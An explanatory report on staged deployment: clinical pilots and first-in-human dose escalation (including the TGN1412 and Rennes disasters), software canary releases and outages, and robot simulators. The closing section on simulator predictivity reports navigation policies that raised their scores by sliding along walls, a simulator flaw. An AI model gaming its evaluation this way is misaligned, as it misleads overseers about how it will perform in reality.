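Sim argues that the effect measured in a pilot should play no part in a formal decision to proceed unless researchers combine it with other solid evidence. It also shouldn't determine the size of the full trial, which should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that clinicians judge would matter to patients. Queen Mary University of London's *Resources for pilot and feasibility studies* gives similar advice.

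Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, argue against ignoring the treatment effect measured in a pilot. They accept that a conventional significance test is unsuitable, since a pilot with 35 people per group has only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. But ignoring the effect amounts to using a test that every treatment passes, and a very lenient test can do better. If researchers stop only when the treatment group does at least 0.16 standard deviations worse than the control group, they stop a quarter of useless treatments and lose fewer than 3 percent of those with a true effect of 0.3.

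Wilson and colleagues applied this idea to a pilot of support for adults with learning disabilities and diabetes. Their best design had 41 people per group and a test that 39 percent of ineffective treatments and 89 percent of treatments that reached the target would pass. Given their assumptions about costs and likely effects, using this test was worth as much as recruiting 66 fewer participants.

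Their calculation also assumes that outcomes follow the same distribution in the pilot and the full trial, which is often false for behavioural programmes. If favourable conditions add 0.35 standard deviations to the pilot's effect, the lenient test stops fewer than 2 percent of useless treatments instead of a quarter. Wilson and colleagues are right that a bad result is informative, especially under favourable conditions, but a good result under those conditions is weak evidence that the treatment works.

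### Using a pilot to gauge difficulty

Operators can set in advance the thresholds at which they would stop, which medical researchers call progression criteria. The *E-PAtS trial* (2026), which tests a support programme for families of young children with intellectual disabilities, has an internal pilot with three possible outcomes. If at least 80 percent of families are still taking part after four months, the retention result is green and no changes are needed. Between 50 and 79 percent is amber, which means improvements are needed, and below 50 percent is red, which means the full trial is not feasible. The pilot has similar thresholds for recruitment and adherence to the programme.

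Thresholds work better for retention than for effects. In a trial of 100 families who drop out independently of each other, a true retention rate of 70 percent gives only about a 2 percent chance of a green result. The amber category is optional. Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), in *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, found that three outcomes are generally no more efficient than two, though they allow other information to be considered. The evidence that criteria improve forecasts is weak. In Ying and Ehrhardt's sample, pilots with criteria were about 1.9 times as likely to have a full trial that matched or beat their screening rate, but the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 5.97, and enrolment and retention showed no such association.

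A hospital robot's equivalents of retention are rates that every trip helps to measure, such as how often it asks for help or finds a door blocked. Comparing two wards that differ only slightly takes much more data, as does comparing the two routes to the laboratory.

Who runs the pilot matters as much as its length. If the manufacturer's engineers free the robot whenever it gets stuck, the pilot measures how the robot does with their help. To make the pilot match deployment, the operators can either leave the robot to the ordinary staff during the pilot, including staff in wards that didn't volunteer, or keep the engineers on after deployment. If they change the robot or its duties after the pilot, they need to measure the affected rates again.

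A manufacturer that uses pilots to choose among hospitals also has to allow for luck. Suppose ten hospitals are equally hard and the robot asks for help on 30 percent of trips in each. After pilots of 50 trips, the lowest rate among the ten will be about 20 percent on average. If the manufacturer deploys the robot in that hospital, requests for help will seem to rise by half although nothing has changed. A second short pilot there would give a fairer estimate, because its results played no part in the choice.

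## Raising exposure in steps: first doses in humans

First trials of a new drug raise exposure in steps, whereas a pilot normally tests one level. The steps are needed because nobody knows beforehand how much of the drug people can tolerate. Researchers give a small dose to a few people, wait, and use the results to decide whether the next few can take more. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes these phase 1 trials as typically involving 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, in groups of three to six. The exception is cancer drugs that damage DNA, which researchers test in patients.

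Dose escalation is a form of learning under a safety constraint. Each dose is a policy, acceptable if it harms no more than a set share of the people who take it. As in SafeOpt, researchers judge the next dose from the doses already tested, assuming that a slightly higher dose is only slightly more harmful.

Small groups usually reveal only common harms. Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of Pfizer's trials that counted 34 serious adverse events among 11,028 healthy volunteers. At that rate, a group of six has about a 2 percent chance of having a serious adverse event. If a dose harms nobody in a group of six, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

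### The 3+3 rule

The traditional rule in cancer trials counts side effects severe enough to limit the dose. It works as follows:

1. Give the dose to three patients. If none is harmed, move up to the next dose.
2. If one is harmed, give the same dose to three more patients. Move up only if none of these three is harmed.
3. If two or more patients are harmed at a dose, stop there and go back to the next lower one.

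If a dose harms each patient with probability p, the chance of moving past it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is harmed and none of the next three is. For a dose that harms 20 percent of patients, the sum is 0.512 + 0.197, or 71 percent. For a dose that harms 40 percent, it is 0.216 + 0.093, or 31 percent.

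Suppose five doses harm 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent of patients, and doctors would accept 20 percent. If we ignore any patients added after the rule steps back down, it picks the right dose 43 percent of the time, a lower dose or none 38 percent of the time, and a higher dose 19 percent of the time. The rule makes so many mistakes partly because it uses only the last three or six results and doesn't account for how much harm the doctors would accept.

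### Using all the results

Two other methods start from a target rate of harm and use the results from every dose. Both assume a family of curves that relate dose to harm, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each curve after every group. The continual reassessment method then chooses the dose whose estimated rate of harm is closest to the target. Escalation with overdose control chooses the highest dose whose rate of harm has at most a set probability, often 25 percent, of exceeding the target.

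In practice the family contains infinitely many curves, but three are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the target is 20 percent and researchers consider these three possibilities equally likely:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Moderate drug | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Harsh drug | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

If three patients take each of the first two doses and none is harmed, the probability that the drug is mild rises from 33 to 45 percent. Three more patients then take dose 3. The next group's dose depends on how many of them are harmed:

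| Harmed at dose 3 | 3+3 rule | Continual reassessment | Overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 3 | Dose 3 |
| 1 of 3 | Dose 3 | Dose 3 | Dose 2 |
| 2 of 3 | Dose 2 | Dose 2 | Dose 2 |

If nobody is harmed, the estimated rate of harm is 16 percent for dose 3 and 30 percent for dose 4, so continual reassessment stays at dose 3. If one patient is harmed, the estimate for dose 3 is 22 percent, which is still close to the target. But there is now a 27 percent chance that the drug is harsh and that dose 3 is well over the target, so overdose control moves to a lower dose.

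With these curves, either method reaches dose 4 soonest when nine patients in a row take dose 3 without harm. If dose 3 harms 20 percent of patients, this happens only 13 percent of the time, while the 3+3 rule moves up 71 percent of the time. A longer trial can still reach dose 4 after an occasional case of harm. The extra caution also slows the trial when the drug is mild and dose 4 is the right dose. Nine patients in a row then avoid harm 39 percent of the time, while the 3+3 rule moves up 91 percent of the time.

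Both methods depend on the curves the researchers start with. All three curves rise gradually, so good results at low doses always make higher doses look safer. If a drug is harmless up to some threshold and dangerous above it, each step towards the threshold lowers the methods' estimates of the risk above it.

### From animals to the first human dose

Researchers usually base the starting dose on the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the tested animals show no harm. They convert it to a human dose and divide that by a safety factor. The conversion has to account for body size, since a mouse eliminates most drugs much faster for its weight than a person does.

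Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, show how uncertain such conversions can be. They use made-up data for four animal species to predict human clearance, the volume of blood the body clears of a drug each minute. They assume that clearance equals a × Wᵇ, where W is body weight, and fit a and b to the data. The fitted curve explains 94 percent of the variation and predicts a clearance of 110 millilitres per minute for a person of 70 kilograms. But the 95 percent prediction interval is wide, from about 6 to 1,970, because there are only four data points and a person weighs more than any of the animals. Total exposure is the dose divided by the clearance, so a person whose clearance was at the bottom of the interval would have 18 times the expected exposure.

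Even a perfect conversion for size doesn't guarantee that people will react as the animals did. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes what happened with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Several species had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and 43 patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks without apparent liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five patients died, and two survived only with transplants. In a later experiment, woodchucks with hepatitis B seemed well for eight weeks, but from the 12th week they lost weight and showed similar liver damage. A longer test in a suitable animal could therefore have revealed the danger.

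Researchers can instead start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose at which they expect any effect in people. They can estimate it partly from experiments on human cells. If a drug is much more potent in people than in animals, the MABEL can be far below a dose derived from the NOAEL.

### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero developed for autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. It bound to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activated them without the second signal they normally need. Attarwala reports that monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram for four weeks. The first human dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

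The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs what happened in London on 13 March 2006. Six volunteers received the drug and two a placebo. The six infusions of the drug began between 8:00 and 9:00, an average of 12 minutes apart. Symptoms began one to two hours after the infusions, and by midnight all six men needed intensive care. They had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release signalling molecules that cause inflammation throughout the body. According to NIBSC, the British laboratory that examined the drug, some spent up to 16 days in intensive care. All six survived, but one lost fingers and toes.

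NIBSC found that the drug was identical to the material used in the animal tests, so contamination was not the cause. In a statement reproduced in AnimalResearch.info's *Investigations into adverse incidents during clinical trials of TGN1412*, the British regulator blamed a biological action in humans that "apparently adequate" tests had not predicted. TeGenero had chosen monkeys because their CD28 was supposedly identical to the human version, but Attarwala cites later work that found differences of up to 4 percent where the antibody binds. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review of antibody design, says that human and monkey cells express CD28 differently, and that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which also has to bind before the cells activate.

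The starting dose was too high for a drug that worked this way. Attarwala writes that TeGenero took the minimal effect level into account, but *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* traces the dose to the NOAEL. The latter also reports a calculation by the official British inquiry, which found that the first dose would have occupied 86 to 91 percent of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. In the simplest model of binding,

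share of receptors occupied = C/(C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half of them. At 90 percent, C is nine times K. At 10 percent, C is a ninth of K, or 81 times lower. A dose meant to occupy only 10 percent would therefore have been about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, which is also the figure that Sims gives for 10 percent occupancy in slides on calculating the MABEL. A later laboratory measurement put the occupancy at the actual dose lower, at 45 to 80 percent, but even that makes the dose at least seven times too high by the same standard.

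In a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, quoted by the Royal Statistical Society, an immunologist had told the ethics committee that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be completely excluded. The committee did not question a plan to dose eight people within two hours. If the staff had waited two hours after the first infusion of the drug, they would probably have seen the reaction in one man and spared the other five.

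### BIA 10-2474

The next disaster, in a trial of BIA 10-2474, happened after many careful steps. The drug, from the Portuguese company Bial, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a signalling molecule in the brain. Bial hoped it would relieve pain and hired Biotrial to test it in Rennes. According to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), commissioned by the French medicines agency ANSM, volunteers first took single doses from 0.25 up to 100 milligrams. Other groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 milligrams a day for ten days. None of these 84 people had a serious reaction.

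On 6 January 2016, six volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man to fall ill was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had trouble with coordination or memory when they left hospital.

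The committee concluded that the harm came from the total amount of the drug the men had taken over repeated doses. The 20-milligram group had taken 200 milligrams over ten days, and the first man fell ill after taking 250 milligrams over five days. The committee thought surplus drug had most likely built up in the brain and attached to something other than FAAH, but could not establish what.

The animal tests were unusually extensive, covering four species at very high doses, but they greatly underestimated the drug's potency in people. They implied that 10 to 40 milligrams would block FAAH completely. In the volunteers, 0.25 milligrams blocked about half of it and 5 milligrams nearly all. A daily dose of 50 milligrams was therefore ten times what was needed for the intended effect, and the excess could only have other effects. Bial had planned to go up to 100 milligrams. This was consistent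 with the animal data, being close to the 96 milligrams that the committee calculated from the NOAEL, but nobody revised the plan when the human data showed how little of the drug was enough.

Sources disagree about whether the animal studies gave any warning of brain damage. The committee found nothing in them that should have prevented a human trial. It cautioned that anyone searching through so many high-dose experiments after an accident would probably find something that seemed to fit. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (2026), a review of drugs that block FAAH, reports that animals showed weakness and poor coordination even below toxic doses.

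Experience with similar drugs was also misleading. About ten other FAAH inhibitors had caused no such harm, and by the formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, ten successes out of ten give the next drug a 92 percent chance of success. But BIA 10-2474 was much less selective than some of its predecessors. It began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, while the ratio for a Pfizer drug was about 14,000. CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration later concluded that the toxicity was unique to this drug.

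The size and timing of the dose increases made matters worse. Each earlier step had doubled the daily dose, but the last multiplied it by 2.5, from 20 to 50 milligrams. Blood measurements from the 20-milligram group were not ready, so the decision to raise the dose relied on measurements from the 10-milligram group. The missing data mattered because exposure started to rise faster than the dose at about 20 milligrams a day. Single doses of 100 milligrams had suggested that the body eliminates half of the drug in about ten hours. At that rate, blood levels should have come within 1 percent of their plateau after three daily doses, but in some of the men taking 50 milligrams, levels were still rising after the fifth or sixth dose.

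A second official inquiry, *Enquete sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), found that the trial's design had broken no rules but that the choice of 50 milligrams was not cautious enough. It also criticised how Biotrial responded to the first illness. Staff gave the other men another dose without asking the hospital about the first man, who had been there for over ten hours and had deteriorated by early morning. They also didn't tell the others about his condition or ask whether they still wanted to take part. The ANSM committee inferred from the continued dosing that Biotrial had seen no link to the drug, but the inquiry found that Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when the man went to hospital.

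### Lower starts, first volunteers and waiting periods

The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first trials in humans after the TGN1412 trial and revised it after the volunteer's death in Rennes. The revision took effect in February 2018. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* (Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues, 2018) summarises it from a talk by David Jones, a toxicologist at the British regulator. Under the revised guideline, healthy volunteers should start below the dose at which the drug has a pharmacological effect, unless the researchers can justify a higher dose. The protocol has to set a maximum exposure, a maximum duration and rules for stopping, and researchers have to adjust later doses based on results from earlier groups.

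The maximum exposure usually comes from the NOAEL, the highest dose that caused no observed adverse effects in animals. This limit would not have prevented the accident in Rennes, because the 50-milligram dose was well below the 96 milligrams that the animal tests seemed to allow. The requirement to adjust the doses would have been more useful, since the human data had already shown that 5 milligrams was enough.

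Another precaution is sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug before the rest of the group, often alongside one who receives a placebo. If a dose harms everyone, as TGN1412 did, one sentinel is enough to reveal it. If it harms one person in five, the sentinel is unharmed 80 percent of the time, and the rest of the group then receives the dose.

The sentinel is useful only if the others wait long enough. Biotrial used sentinels for single doses but not for repeated ones. If it had given one man in the last group a head start of one day, the others would each have taken four doses, 200 milligrams in total, by the time he fell ill on his fifth day. The delay might have spared them, but only if the staff had stopped the trial that night. With a head start of five days, the others would not yet have taken any.

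The Royal Statistical Society therefore recommends that researchers justify the interval between volunteers for each drug and state how long laboratory results will take. The ANSM committee recommends getting blood measurements from the previous dose group before raising the dose, and planning for the most extreme results as well as the average. It also recommends making the steps proportionally smaller towards the end, when each one adds the most drug. If the last step in Rennes had been from 20 to 30 milligrams, the men would have reached a total of 250 milligrams on the ninth day instead of the fifth. This would have left more time to notice that the drug was accumulating, though it might not have prevented the harm.

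### When steps are informative

Small steps are useful if harm increases gradually with exposure. TGN1412 harmed volunteers at the first step, so there were no earlier results to learn from. With BIA 10-2474, many earlier results gave little indication of how close the doses were to the threshold for harm. A hospital could have the same problem if it adds robots one at a time. A single robot may pass stretchers safely for months, but two may block a narrow corridor when they meet, and the hospital can't learn how often that will happen by running only one.

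The harm also has to appear before the next step. Twelve minutes between infusions was too short to reveal a reaction that took an hour or two, and four weeks was too short to reveal the harm from fialuridine. A trial with five doses and a 13-week wait after each would take more than a year, so researchers have to decide which delayed harms are plausible enough to wait for. If nurses gradually learn to ignore a robot's warning sound, a week at each speed may also be too short.

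Finally, someone has to recognise the harm. Two volunteers who took 10 milligrams of BIA 10-2474 a day had brief episodes of blurred vision. The trial's monitors dismissed the episodes, partly because nobody at higher doses reported any, and it remains unclear whether they were a warning. The trial didn't systematically test memory or thinking, even though the drug acted on the brain. Its rules halted escalation only if four of the eight volunteers in a group had severe reactions, although only six of the eight received the drug. Jones thinks accidents like the one in Rennes will remain possible as long as researchers believe that an effect isn't harmful if it follows from a drug's intended action.

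Researchers can partly check the first condition during the trial by measuring what the drug does in the body before it causes harm. In Rennes, blood tests showed that 5 milligrams blocked FAAH almost completely, so higher doses could add little benefit. The tests couldn't show at what dose the drug became dangerous.

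## Canary releases of software

Software companies also raise exposure in steps, with two advantages over drug researchers. They can often withdraw a bad change within minutes, and a large service receives enough requests to compare the new and old versions at the same time. A canary release uses both advantages. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services reliable, defines it as a partial and temporary deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of that change. In Google's experience, changes to programs and their settings trigger most incidents.

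A typical canary release works as follows:

1. Send a small share of the traffic, say 5 percent, to servers that run the new version. These are the canary.
2. Start an equal number of servers with the old version and send them the same amount and type of traffic. These are the control group.
3. Compare the two groups on metrics such as failed requests and response times.
4. If the canary is clearly worse, return its traffic to the old version. Otherwise increase its share and compare again, until the new version handles everything.

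The equal control group comes from Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to a widely used release tool. Google's chapter compares the canary with the rest of the service, which is simpler, but servers that have just started may behave differently from those that have run for weeks. Both guides advise against comparing the canary with the service as it was before the change. For a Monday release, for example, this would confuse the effect of the change with the effect of the weekend ending.

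*Canary Analysis* (2018) describes the service that Google uses for this comparison. The service tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether either is healthy. If the new version overloads a database that both groups use, both slow down and the comparison may show no difference. Google therefore recommends checking fixed limits as well.

### Size, duration and harm

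If a faulty version fails 20 percent of its requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail. A smaller or shorter canary does less harm but reveals less. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at three in the morning can miss them. A company that releases 20 changes a day can't watch each one for a week, and Google advises against running several canaries at once because their effects can mix. Google suggests starting with a small canary and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and leaving subtler metrics to larger stages.

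The number of requests needed depends mostly on how small a difference the operators want to detect. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² requests.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If each group receives ten requests a second and the old version fails 0.1 percent of them, the formula gives these approximate results:

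| Failure rate of the new version | Requests per group | Duration | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 46 hours | 165 |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes | 23 |
| 1% | 1,060 | 2 minutes | 10 |

A canary with ten times the traffic would detect the doubled rate in four minutes instead of 39, but it would cause the same 23 or so extra failures. Keeping the canary's share of traffic small mainly limits the harm from severe faults while the operators react. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second, a new version fails all of them, and withdrawing it takes five minutes. A canary with 1 percent of the traffic would fail 3,000 requests in that time, compared with 300,000 for a full release.

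When failures are rare, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 23 extra failures, whether the original rate is one in a thousand or one in a million, though the test takes longer at the lower rate. For a website, 23 extra failed requests are a minor problem. If a manufacturer tested a robot update in the same way and the failures were collisions, the test would cause about 23 extra collisions. With ten robots in each group, 50 trips per robot per day and an original rate of one collision per thousand trips, it would also take 47 days.

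Adding metrics increases the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent metrics, each tested at the 5 percent level, a harmless change has a 46 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen metrics and choosing those that best reflect problems users would notice.

Operators can also test a new version without exposing users to it, by sending it a copy of the real traffic and discarding its answers. The requests are realistic, but Google warns that the copies can interfere with the live system. If both versions use the same cache, for example, the answer to each copied request may already be stored there, which makes the new version look faster than it is. Artificial requests have other problems, such as that they might charge real credit cards on a billing system.

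### Checking continuously without false alarms

The formula assumes the operators look at the results once, after 39 minutes. In practice they want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they keep looking, and every look is another chance for a false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, gave none.

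Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, explain one such test as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets on which version will produce the next failure. If the versions are equally reliable and receive equal traffic, each failure is equally likely to come from either, so fair odds pay double. After n failures, k of them from the canary, the gambler puts (k + 1)/(n + 2) of the stake on the canary and the rest on the old version. Over time, the stake becomes

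2ⁿ × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Operators who withdraw the new version when the stake reaches 20 therefore raise a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, however often they check the results. Busy hours don't distort the test if they increase failures in both groups by the same proportion.

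If every failure comes from the canary, the stake is 16 after seven failures and 28 after eight, so the test stops at the eighth. A version that fails 20 percent of its requests reaches eight failures after about 40 requests, or four seconds at ten requests a second. A test with a fixed length of 39 minutes would let it fail 4,700 requests. If the new version only doubles the failure rate, two thirds of the failures come from the canary, and the stake reaches 20 after about 90 failures. That typically takes 50 minutes and causes 30 extra failures, slightly more than the fixed test. The sequential test is therefore a good choice when operators don't know how bad a fault might be, which is usually the case.

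If the versions are equally good, a sequential test can run forever. Lindon and colleagues add a second rule, which ends the test once the data show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains that the best kind of sequential test depends on whether data arrive continuously or in batches, and on whether the company can estimate how large the experiment will get.

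Lindon and colleagues, who work at Netflix, report two of its canary releases. In one, the new version of the app took longer to start videos, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. The typical delay grew by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds, but the slowest starts got worse by more. Customers with slow connections are the most likely to leave, so the test compares the whole range of delays, not just the average. In the other release, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos at all. The test detected it in 11 seconds, while Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. In a third case, described by Lindon and Malek, the test took less than a second to find a fault that would have affected about 60 percent of devices. Netflix chose these examples, so they show how fast the method can be but not how often it misses a fault.

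### Gandalf

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) provides more systematic evidence from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and nearly half of its clusters of machines received several updates on the same day. When machines began to fail, engineers had to work out which update, if any, was responsible.

Gandalf automates this. It treats a fault as evidence against the updates a machine received shortly before it, and as evidence in favour of those the machine received afterwards. Faults within an hour of an update count the most. Gandalf also checks what share of the machines with a given fault had recently received the update. One part of the system decides within about five minutes, using data from the hour before and after each update. Another takes about three hours and uses 30 days of data to look for problems that develop more slowly.

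Li and colleagues report results for eight months between January and November 2018. For software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures, and 92.4 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). They also report 100 percent recall, by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a severe outage. This is a weaker claim than the usual meaning, that the system caught every real fault.

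For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf had a reported precision of 94.9 percent and a reported recall of 99.8 percent over more than 1,200 regional deployments. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, a recall of about 95 percent. The 99.8 percent figure matches the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing. The results are good with either recall figure, but without data from a comparable period before Gandalf, we can't tell how many outages it prevented.

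A short canary release would have missed some of the faults. One network update skipped a version of a hardware component, and machines began to crash between 24 and 72 hours later. As with drug doses, a stage can reveal harm only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. Another fault appeared only in a region in southern France, late in the rollout, because of a conflict with different software there. People can also overrule a correct warning. When Gandalf stopped one update at an early stage, the responsible team considered the failures unrelated and asked to continue. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found the bug.

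Other operators have published less detail. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that more than 80 percent of service releases at CloudKitchens go through a canary. That figure shows how much the company relies on the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

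### Outages that staging did not prevent

In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). The company's security program receives frequent updates that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of update had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. In the tests and all earlier updates, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July an update put a specific condition in that field, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the value.

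CrowdStrike did not stage this update. It later found that updates of this type should have a staged rollout, and introduced one. The crash occurred as soon as Windows sent the program the relevant kind of message, so even a small canary release would probably have revealed it.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) lists its record of successful releases, including three in April, among its reasons for releasing the July update. But none of the earlier updates used the 21st field, so they would have gone equally well with or without the fault, just as trips that avoid the scanning room look the same in both hospitals.

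On 18 November 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, gradually changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a query to this database produced a file that helped Cloudflare's network recognise bots. Wherever the new permissions applied, the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics of web traffic, and the software that read it could handle at most 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit. Although the permissions were changed gradually, the file went to the entire network within minutes, and many websites showed error pages from about 11:20 until 14:30.

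The gradual change to the database made the fault harder to diagnose. Because only some of the database servers had the new permissions, good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually increasing how much of each web request it could inspect, to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so Cloudflare switched it off. This seemed harmless because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic. According to Cloudflare, the change bypassed staging and went through a system that changes settings everywhere at once. In the plan it announced two weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) reported that the incident affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

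Cloudflare already released new versions of its programs in stages, but not changes to their settings, because attackers change their methods quickly and a slow rollout leaves customers unprotected. But in both outages the bad settings brought down the network within seconds, so even a first stage of a few minutes would probably have caught them. Cloudflare (2026) reports that most internal changes to settings now spread gradually, with automatic monitoring and withdrawal. Some changes start with customers who don't pay, which puts the company's most important customers at less risk. However, if free customers use fewer features, the first stage may miss faults in the features they don't use.

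### Whether past canaries can measure difficulty

A canary measures whether one change makes the chosen metrics worse in this environment during the test. A long series of canaries might measure how hard the environment is to change safely, but a single canary doesn't. Google suggests doing something similar on a small scale by setting the size and length of new canaries according to how often past ones failed, instead of always assuming the worst.

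Gandalf's figures include 39 real faults in about 1,200 deployments, so roughly 3 percent of these changes caused trouble. But this rate also depends on how careful the programmers were and how many faults they caught in earlier tests, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the environment is easy.

An operator can separate the difficulty of an environment from the quality of the changes by making the same changes in several places. Suppose a manufacturer sends the same 60 updates to its robots in two hospitals, and has to withdraw 6 in the first and 15 in the second. If the hospitals were equally difficult, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3 percent of the time. The manufacturer would first have to check that the second hospital's staff don't simply report more problems. If they don't, then since the robots and updates are the same, it could reasonably expect the next update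 to need a slower rollout in the second hospital.

Predicting the risk of an individual change is harder. Li and colleagues write that Gandalf would be more useful if it could predict a rollout's quality beforehand, but they leave this for future work. They are sceptical about learning from past failures because the system, its users and its faults keep changing, and a new update may not fail the way old ones did.

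Cloudflare's engineers turn lessons from past incidents into rules, and AI systems check all new code against them before release. The company says these rules would have stopped the changes behind both outages. That is a weak test, since the engineers wrote the rules with those outages in mind. A better test would be to count how many later faults the rules catch and how many harmless changes they hold up.

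CrowdStrike's fault suggests another warning sign, which is that a change uses something no earlier release has used. An automatic check could have detected that the 21st field held a specific condition for the first time. This would have shown that the earlier successes were little evidence that the update was safe, though not that it was dangerous. For new versions of language models, even recognising a failure is harder, because some answers usually improve while others get worse (Burns, 2025, *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*).

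A system that keeps learning also changes after its canary has ended. Operators can freeze the policy in use, train a new one on the data it collects, and release that as a canary. But frequent updates leave little time for each comparison. With 500 trips a day in each group and a new policy every day, the manufacturer could reliably detect a rise in the collision rate from 0.1 percent only if the new rate was close to 2 percent. Smaller increases would add up. If each of ten updates raised the collision rate by a tenth, the last version would collide 2.6 times as often as the first, even though no single comparison had shown a difference. The manufacturer would be more likely to notice the increase if it kept some robots on the original policy and compared each new version with those as well.

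## Simulators and staged trials for robots and driverless cars

A canary release of new robot software can cause real collisions, so developers first test as much as they can in simulators. These tests are useful to a hospital planning a deployment only if what is difficult in the simulator is also difficult in the hospital itself.

### Comparing simulated and real performance

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared real and simulated runs for indoor navigation. They arranged a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three layouts with increasing numbers of cardboard obstacles, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Nine navigation policies then made the same trips in the real room and the simulator. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the tuned simulator took less than a minute.

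If sᵢ is the success rate of policy i in the simulator, rᵢ is its success rate on the real robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, the simulated-to-real correlation is

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

It is 1 if the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they show no linear trend.

With the settings from a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation was 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in the simulator, but their success on the real robot varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real one stopped. The policies had learned to raise their scores by hitting walls and sliding along them, which let them cut corners through places where a real robot can't go.

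Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings. The best one turned sliding off and raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.84. On a second measure, which also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88, and the number of misordered pairs of policies fell from nine to five out of 36. They chose and judged the settings on the same real runs, so the correlation would probably be lower in a new building. Nine policies are also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.84, and from −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18.

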